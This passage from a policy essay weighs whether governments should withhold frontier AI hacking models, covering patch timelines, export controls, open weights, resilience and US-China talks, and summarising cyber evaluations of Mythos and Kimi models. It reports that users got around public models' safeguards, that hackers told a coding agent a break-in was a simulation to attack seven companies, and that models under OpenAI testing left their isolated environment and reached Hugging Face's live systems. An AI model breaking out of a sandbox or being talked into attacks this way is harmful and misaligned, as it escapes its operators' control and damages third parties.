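The result also depends on when defenders start. Healthcare providers who joined Glasswing in June had missed almost two months, a delay that would leave this hospital exposed for nearly four months. Early government access also takes time from defenders, unless officials use it for repairs. Thirty days of such access would cut the software company's margin from 91 days to 61, and the 90 days in the rejected draft would have cut it to one day.

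The six-month gap is an assumption. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind. At three months, even the software company would have only a day left. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

An average of two weeks per patch may also be too optimistic when thousands of flaws are found at once. Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. To fix them all in six months, maintainers would need to patch about 150 a week, but by 22 May they had patched 75 in total. Companies can move faster on code they own. Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers that ran on a model already on general sale, and in the first three weeks those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

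Installing patches a month sooner helps defenders as much as delaying the rival by another month, and it doesn't require secrecy. Rosen and Covino similarly argue in *After Mythos* that restricted access gives defenders an advantage only if agencies also share information fast enough for timely patching. Withholding and faster repair work best together, but if a government can fund only one, repair looks safer.

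### Removing the skill from the model

A developer can also try to build a model that lacks the dangerous skill. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can vet their users.

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. It kept general coding but removed hacking material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

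The removal therefore erased only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor. The model still succeeds four times in five, which makes it a capable hacker, and anyone with the weights and enough compute could presumably train some of the missing material back in. The removal looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and this would matter a good deal if the extra failures were on the most dangerous tasks.

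Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which leaves it free to publish whatever other models can already do. The Chinese government has also proposed selective controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of AI tools that find flaws.

### Dual-use skills, leaks and outsiders

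Moonshot's result supports a common objection to selective withholding, that the dangerous skill is hard to separate from the useful ones. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is good at hacking because it is good at understanding and changing complex software. If so, a developer has to withhold the whole model or rely on refusals.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards. Ferren reports that critics complained it refused every question about cybersecurity, which made it useless to many defenders. Meanwhile, the White House learned that users could sometimes get around the safeguards in public models. Anthropic had admitted at the start of the month that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

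Withholding the whole model is safer, but it also denies the model to people who want it for chemistry or ordinary programming. The policy also needs a way to end. Anthropic made general release depend on better safeguards rather than on how many flaws defenders had repaired, so the restriction could continue after the patching it was meant to allow was finished. Anthropic still limited access to a small set of vetted organisations when it introduced a later version, Mythos 5.1, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

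Vetted groups also leak. According to Ferren, reports that unauthorised parties had got into restricted models helped turn the White House against its own strategy. The risk grows with membership, and Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. A leak of API access is less serious than a stolen copy of the weights, since the developer can close the account. Ferren would accept some leakage to reach as many defenders as possible. By the subtraction, he is right when the extra defenders would otherwise finish late, but not when a leak gives a hostile state months of use it would not have had.

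Limiting access to a small group of companies leaves most defenders without it. When members fix their software, everyone who installs the updates is protected, which is the best argument for starting with companies whose software is widely used. But those fixes don't protect systems that no member maintains, such as a water company's old control system. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects as the fragile parts of the system, and recommends giving them money and technical help as well as tools.

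Chinese companies are outsiders too, although they also benefit when global software gets patched. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a model from either country crosses a defined threshold. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos, up to a set limit, to test the code of selected Chinese firms. Beijing seems unlikely to accept this, because engineers at an American company would learn where important Chinese systems are weak before anyone had repaired them.

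## The case against withholding: wider sales, open models, resilience and agreements

Opponents of withholding disagree widely about what to do instead. Nvidia and several White House officials want American chips and models in as many countries as possible. Scholars who study how technologies spread think a country gains more from using AI widely than from owning the best model. Others would make hospitals, banks and power grids harder to damage, or seek an agreement with Beijing. A government could combine some of these policies, but not all of them.

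### Selling widely

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his fullest case against chip controls in an April 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang*. He describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and chips, models and applications among the layers above, and thinks American companies should try to win every layer. In his view, chip controls sacrifice one layer to benefit another.

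Huang says that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that while they use Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, the models they build run best on Nvidia hardware. Many of these models are open-weight, so they spread to the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and the countries that adopt them have a reason to buy American chips. If Washington shuts Nvidia out, he argues, the same developers will write for Huawei, and in a few years the most widely used free models will run best on Chinese hardware.

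Huang told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the United States had already made this mistake with 5G, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He argued that the controls could give Huawei a protected home market where it could improve its products before selling them abroad. He still wants Americans to get the best chips first, and accepts that national security should set the limits.

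Some White House officials reason similarly. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), the adviser Sriram Krishnan said "the metric is market share" when defining a win, and suggested counting how much text the world's AI systems process on American technology. David Sacks, another Trump adviser, said that diffusion "is how technology companies win", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race*. But Sacks also said in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* that there were good arguments for keeping leading-edge chips from China. He would sell China older chips to take business from Huawei, according to Lowe's *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025).

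The America First Policy Institute, which published Mahmood's strategy of denial, has also made a case for exports. Its *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts a "technology moat", in which each new user makes American systems more attractive to the next. The two documents are compatible if the exports go to countries other than China.

Nvidia would make a lot of money from wider sales. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026), and said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of it had fallen from 95 per cent to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom, and that Huang had lobbied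 successfully against chip restrictions in the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Two days earlier, Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China illicitly, though he denied knowingly selling to smugglers. He told the senators that until recently he had not seen "Nvidia's place in geopolitics" clearly enough, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). This makes him a poor witness on smuggling but has no bearing on whether Huawei gains from a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that this part of his case still holds after the scandal.

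The claim that sales bring influence is weaker. A customer's dependence gives Washington influence only if Washington can threaten to cut off supplies, and each threat gives customers a reason to find another supplier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American chip policy as already too erratic for allies to plan around. Beijing seems to want to avoid dependence. In September 2025 it ordered Chinese companies to stop buying certain Nvidia processors, and Webull reported that Sacks took this as evidence that "China is not desperate for our chips". In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products. American sales may therefore create little dependence in China, whatever Washington allows. The argument is stronger for countries such as India or Brazil, which have no domestic equivalent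 of Huawei.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, also doubted that Nvidia's customers get locked in, because Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work. But DeepSeek moved its V4 model from American hardware to entirely Chinese chips and software in just over a year, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The move supports Huang's fear that Chinese developers will leave, but suggests that Nvidia's hold on them was weaker than he says.

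Cyberattack is the hardest scenario for supporters of wider sales to answer. Patel argued that a state with a million copies of a hacking model is more dangerous than one with a thousand, and that every extra chip allows more copies. Huang answered that China already has more than enough computing power for such attacks, that America should stay ahead, and that researchers from both countries should agree on what not to use AI for. Patel pointed out that the founders of Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage of compute. Pressed further, Huang said "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thinks the benefits to American industry outweigh the risk. That is open to reasonable debate, but those benefits don't make hacking less likely.

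### Wide use instead of the best model

Another group of critics doubts that having the best model matters so much. Their main influence is Jeffrey Ding, whose historical work suggests that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor credit Ding with showing that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that these differences have a major effect on their growth and power.

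Suppose, for example, that American AI saves workers 30 per cent of their time on any task where they use it, and they use it for a fifth of their work. The country saves 6 per cent of its working time. A rival whose AI saves only 24 per cent, but whose workers use it for two-fifths of their work, saves 9.6 per cent. Denying the rival a better model would keep its 24 per cent from rising, but would not lead Americans to use AI for more of their work. To achieve that, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend training workers, opening up government data and improving the power grid.

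Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) apply this reasoning to American policy in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed over three years of tightening chip controls, and that the controls may have helped to narrow it by forcing Chinese developers to build something cheap, open and self-sufficient. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

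Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did further damage. The Chinese lab Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. A Japanese lab promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already built national models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They add that American export controls cannot restrict the physical industries where China leads, such as batteries, robotics and rare-earth refining. About 90 per cent of that refining takes place in China.

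The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but it is hard to establish why. For much of the period Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's modified chips or rent better ones abroad, so the record shows only what happened under leaky controls. Nobody knows how fast the gap would have closed under tight controls or none. Eye on China reports that the gap in chips grew while the gap in models shrank, so the controls may have held back China's hardware without slowing its models much. The OpenRouter figures also need some caution, because the service attracts developers who shop around on price, and many large companies buy directly from American labs.

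If Ding is right, China has the same problem. Eye on China describes DeepSeek's adoption within China as constrained. That would help the United States, which could compete on adoption without denying China anything.

This view is also weakest on cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give an attacker real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that slow adoption offers little protection against hackers.

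### Resilience and open weights

Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to such attackers is resilience, a system's capacity to take a shock and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, including export controls, developer licences and bans on open-weight models.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that nonproliferation is brittle. The methods for building capable models are widely known, governments can easily afford the training, and better algorithms keep lowering the cost. Controls therefore have to become harsher over time just to have the same effect. They also leave a country dependent on a single barrier. If it has neglected its other defences, it is exposed all at once when somebody leaks the weights or a rival learns to train its own model.

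They also think nonproliferation does harm even while it works. With fewer developers, more hospitals and banks rely on the same few models, so one flaw can expose all of them. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many organizations relied on it. When only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study them closely enough for some kinds of safety research.

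The 2026 essay lists measures governments could take instead: paying for AI-assisted test attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewarding people who report flaws in those systems. These measures help whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none, whereas restricting access to a model doesn't stop an attacker who can get one elsewhere.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They call chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help for a while. But they want stronger justification the more an intervention does any of these things:

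- restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet;
- burdens companies and users who aren't responsible for the harm;
- relies on executive power instead of normal lawmaking.

The June order on Anthropic's models arguably did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also think withholding gains at most a few months, which makes repair the urgent task. This is largely consistent with the case for selective withholding.

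Their main precedent is less convincing. Security researchers have long had free tools, including "fuzzers", that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Defenders adopted these tools and ended up safer. But a fuzzer mostly finds crashes, and a skilled person then has to work out how to turn a crash into an attack. Mythos can do much of that work itself, so a shortage of skilled people no longer limits attackers as it did with the older tools.

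The bigger difficulty is that governments may not do the work resilience requires. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs Congress, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to act, while a restriction on an AI company may need only an order from the president. They blame the neglect of resilience partly on this difference. A fair comparison would set withholding against the resilience that governments actually fund, which so far is much less than Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

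The case for open-weight models follows from the case for resilience. A small utility can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to its own equipment and keep using it if the supplier raises the price or a government orders the supplier to stop. Outside researchers can examine the model. More developers can compete, which makes it less likely that everyone shares the same flaw. Huang similarly argues that defenders will need thousands of AI agents to watch over other agents, and that small companies will need open models to build them.

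Attackers get the same benefits from open models, including a model that nobody can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a closed model makes misuse easier to monitor. They also accept that more open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to encourage such releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

Their position has developed since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also take automated AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests of it, although in the first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The results matter for their own argument because, if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead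 of a few months could be worth far more than they have assumed.

Resilience helps least against autonomous military systems. A hospital can patch its servers and keep backups, but a navy facing better-guided drones needs weapons to stop them, and it may need good AI to build those weapons. The argument is then about military advantage again, and having several software suppliers doesn't help much.

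### Agreement between rivals

Supporters of an agreement worry that neither country will slow down alone. If both accepted the same limit, each would have less need for a lead, and so less reason to withhold anything.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Neither government took this up. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the state-backed Global Times described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at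 China.

China's official position does leave room for rules. At the White House later that month, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Chinese developers must also pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models registered by the end of 2025 and take this as evidence that China is already cautious. But the reviews cover political content as well as safety, and approving models for release is very different from stopping their development.

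Beijing may have a more practical reason to talk. According to Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), China promotes open AI in public but privately fears Mythos, a closed American model that it cannot use.

The September summit produced much less than a slowdown. The two governments established a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps are useful. A direct channel, for instance, could keep an accident from being mistaken for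 an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Beijing has some reason to be suspicious of a real limit, because a halt would preserve the American lead. In another essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed that the US government have the power to halt dangerous development, and that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. He also supported three bills to tighten export controls, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A Chinese official could easily read the calls for caution and the chip controls as a single plan to keep China behind. Amodei's side would answer that Beijing has more reason to bargain when it is behind. Even so, China would probably want something in return for accepting second place, such as chips or help in securing its software.

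A halt would also need verification, since each side would expect the other to cheat. The most obvious method is to look for the hardware. A ban might cover training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so a run at the threshold would need about 2.9 million chip-days.

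| Chips | Days for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Days if better algorithms need a tenth of the operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 96 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 965 | 96 |

Inspectors could probably find 30,000 chips, which fill a large data centre and use tens of megawatts of electricity. A hidden site with 3,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to train a model that the larger site could train in about three months, so cheating would hardly be worthwhile. But once better algorithms cut the computation needed to a tenth, the hidden site could train an equally good model in about three months. *AI as Normal Technology* also objects that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limit or cover research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than a building.

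Selling chips to China could make a later agreement easier to verify. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips. If China relied on tracked American chips, inspectors would have a rough count of its computing power. Chips that Chinese factories made for Chinese customers would be harder to count, so a policy that hastens China's independence in chips may make an agreement harder to verify.

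Espionage is probably the hardest scenario for an agreement to address. A halt on training would leave both countries with their existing models, and neither would let foreign inspectors watch how its intelligence agencies use them.

### Where the critics disagree

Open weights cause the sharpest conflict. Under a verified halt, no developer could publish a model above the limit, because no government could recall the copies. Washington and Beijing would both need firm control over what their developers release, the sort of power Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid. They call the tension inescapable, because guarding against superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while guarding against people who misuse AI means spreading access to it. They doubt that a compromise would work.

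Huang also supports open models, but he wants the world's developers to keep using American chips and software, which largely means Nvidia's. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about everyone relying on the same few models could also apply to relying on Nvidia.

Krishnan and Sacks also mean something different by "diffusion" than Graylin and Rosenwasser do. They want people everywhere to use American products, and they measure success by market share. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect competition and free models to pass most of the gains on to users, so they don't think any country can keep those gains for itself. They would count it as a gain for the United States, though it would be a loss by Krishnan's measure, if an American factory became more productive by using a free Chinese model.

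## Cyberattack: what a rival could do with frontier AI

Critics of withholding concede more about cyberattack than about most other scenarios. In the usual version, a rival state uses AI models to find unknown software flaws in bulk, breaks into power, water, financial and military networks through them, and stays hidden until a crisis, for instance over Taiwan. It could then cut off electricity or payments to slow an American response. CSIS names the financial sector, the electrical grid and conventional military forces as possible targets for states.

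Some of this has happened without frontier AI. American agencies reported in February 2024 that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had got into communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept some of its access for at least five years. The value of withholding frontier models depends on how much they would add to what skilled people can already do.

### How AI changes the number of attempts

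An attacker has to find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner never intended. Both jobs used to need experts, and even a large state has a limited number of them. CSIS expects AI to make weak attackers more effective and to let strong ones run many attacks at once. The second effect probably matters more to a rival state, which already has good hackers but not enough of their time.

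Suppose a state wants to break into 3,000 small utilities and hospitals, and each network would take an expert 20 hours. That comes to 60,000 hours, or more than 30 people working for a year. If an automated attempt costs £65, the price in a British test, all 3,000 would cost about £195,000. Many attempts would fail, but the attacker could afford that, and targets that weren't worth an expert's time would become worth trying.

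### Tests on simulated networks

The £65 figure comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise results the NCSC published in March 2026 from testing public models on a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 got through more than half of the attack, up from almost no progress by the best model eighteen months earlier, but no model finished it. The models did badly at managing several processes at once and at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily.

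A model finished a test of this kind within about two months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In its main range, "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected database. This would take an expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

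AISI also estimates the longest task, in expert hours, that a model can complete four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so this set of tasks is now too easy to measure the best models.

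The clearest public comparison between Chinese and American models is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July 2026. For it, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

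| Result | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 flaws | about 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32 per cent without ever reaching the top step. The last row rests on few attempts, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, the best open-weight hacking model in June, which reached only step 11 on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found the model much more reliable than earlier open-weight models on long attacks, though it solved none of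 Irregular's harder set of challenges.

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking. A hacker without special access gets the American models with their safeguards on, so the gap for that hacker is smaller than the table suggests, and Kimi K3 may even be more useful.

### Why detection matters so much

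The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers guaranteed a route to the database. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The lack of defenders and alarm penalties affects the comparison between models as well as the raw scores, because an attacker with a weaker model can compensate by trying again, provided nobody notices the failures.

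A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of eventually getting in is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Weaker model (*p* = 10%) | Stronger model (*p* = 65%) |
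|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 95% |
| 50% | 18% | 79% |

The success rates are roughly those from The Last Ones, and both would be lower on a real network. The formula also treats every attempt as independent, which overstates the weaker model's chances, since it might get stuck at the same step every time. Even so, the table suggests that denying a rival the best models helps monitored networks most. A small utility that never checks its alarms gains little, because the weaker model will probably get in eventually.

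### New flaws and working exploits

The ranges use flaws that their designers put there. Anthropic's Mythos Preview drew attention mainly for a different skill, finding new flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

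The same researchers tested whether models could write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline, but some of that rise may have come from the extensive searching that Project Glasswing paid for. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos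 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted.

The difference between finding software flaws and exploiting them affects what a government could still withhold. Anthropic no longer tries to withhold the ability to find them. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models states that Fable 5.1, the public version, will look for flaws in source code for any user. Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks requests to write exploits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

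Mozilla has also used these models to defend Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that each round of work with new Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results when Mozilla ran it on the browser. So software that looks clean after one round of repair may still contain bugs that the model missed, and whoever gets the next model first can find them.

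### The models of autumn 2026

In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published flaws, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Carlini and colleagues had warned that tests on published flaws can't easily separate skill from memory, because the model may have read about the flaws in training. An unnamed security firm gave better evidence of new ability when it reported that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote to the announcement showing that the two models were about level on Anthropic's remaining hacking tests. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, so for the skills those tests measure, Anthropic is mostly withholding permission to use them, through refusals, rather than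 a much stronger model.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that ExploitBench is now essentially too easy for Mythos 5.2. On ExploitGym, a larger test with flaws from the Linux operating system as well as browsers, the model exploited 341 of 869. The test's designers think only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow full code execution, so the model may have exploited about three-fifths of those it could.

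Anthropic nonetheless judges that Mythos 5.2 can't yet run cyber operations entirely by itself while inventing new methods and adapting to stay inside a network. A rival would need the last of these abilities to keep access for years with little human help. thezvi accepts that the tests don't settle the matter but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, which nobody seems to know.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October model trained without hacking material, is harder to compare with other models because Moonshot used its own test. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction in hacking skill unusually frank. But The Indian Express reported that Moonshot also built a similar version without the reduction. If the Chinese government wanted a hacking model, it would presumably ask for that one. Removing the skill from the public weights may slow criminals,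 but it does much less to stop the Chinese government, which has authority over Moonshot.

### The sceptics' case

James Lewis, a fellow at the Washington think tank CEPA, thinks the government exaggerated the risk when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. He argues that the underlying problem is insecure software, which American law has never required companies to fix. He believes at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to America's, and that the United States stands out more for the skill of its operators than for their tools. He also objects that nobody has shown real harm from AI comparable to the documented harm from missiles or chemical weapons.

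Woodward and Rogoyski partly support this. The AI-run campaigns they reviewed got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. An attacker can try default passwords without a frontier model, so withholding frontier models would leave that weakness in place.

However, frontier AI can also make known weaknesses more dangerous. When a company releases a patch, attackers can use it to find the flaw and target customers who haven't installed it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview can turn such flaws into working exploits. As exploits get cheaper and faster to write, known weaknesses become dangerous sooner, which increases the risk to an organisation that takes five months to install patches.

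There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. A Chinese state group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. In August 2026, according to Mediasat, hackers told the Cursor coding agent that a break-in was only a simulation and used it against seven companies. The most telling case was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's poor isolation, which seems right. But unless Hugging Face had neglected basic security, the accident is also a counter-example to their view that AI doesn't yet get attackers into systems where the basics are sound. CSIS mentions a report that Mythos could breach the US government's most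 sensitive classified systems within hours, but this is hard to assess without knowing the conditions of the test.

Lewis is right that none of these incidents damaged a power grid or a water supply. Getting into a network is also much easier than causing a lasting blackout. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. An attack on hundreds of utilities at once would be much worse, since there might not be enough engineers to do this everywhere. No such attack has happened, so estimates of the damage are mostly guesswork.

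### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, because they can search their own source code before releasing it and a single fix protects every customer who installs it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that models were finding flaws in British government systems that would once have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). The NCSC also wants AI agents that search for weaknesses and contain break-ins automatically, though it has warned, according to Futurescot, that frontier AI could tip the balance towards attackers.

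The security company NCC Group adds that defenders can use the best models openly, while attackers have to hide what they are doing. This is true when the models run on an American company's servers, where the developer can watch for suspicious requests, but not once a rival has an equally good model on its own machines. So the defenders' advantage depends partly on withholding, or at least on the rival staying behind.

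CSIS expects defenders to face a period of severe vulnerability before AI-based defences are in place, and notes that their best results so far come from pilots and controlled tests. It cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new flaws more than 10 per cent of the time. Companies are using AI to write far more code, so they may be adding new flaws while they remove old ones.

### How far the scenario supports withholding

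A rival that disabled essential services across a country during a war would cause grave harm. The likelihood of such an attack depends less on AI than on whether the rival wants a war. Volt Typhoon's access suggests that China at least wants the option of attacking this way.

Only part of the scenario depends on frontier models. Intruders can use weaker models, or none, to attack a utility that runs old software and doesn't monitor its network. But breaking into many well-maintained systems takes new flaws and reliable exploits. In July 2026, the best American models could write reliable exploits for about half of the Chrome flaws in the test, while the best open-weight Chinese model couldn't write any.

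Defence is the better first step for weakly protected networks. In the table on detection, raising the chance of noticing a failure from zero to 50 per cent cuts the weaker model's chance of success from 100 to 18 per cent. Withholding the stronger model without improving detection changes nothing, because the weaker one is still certain to succeed. Once defenders can detect failures, the stronger model gives the rival a much better chance, so improving defence makes withholding more valuable. Defence will be harder for water companies and hospitals with equipment that is slow to patch, and they will need money and engineers whether or not frontier models are withheld.

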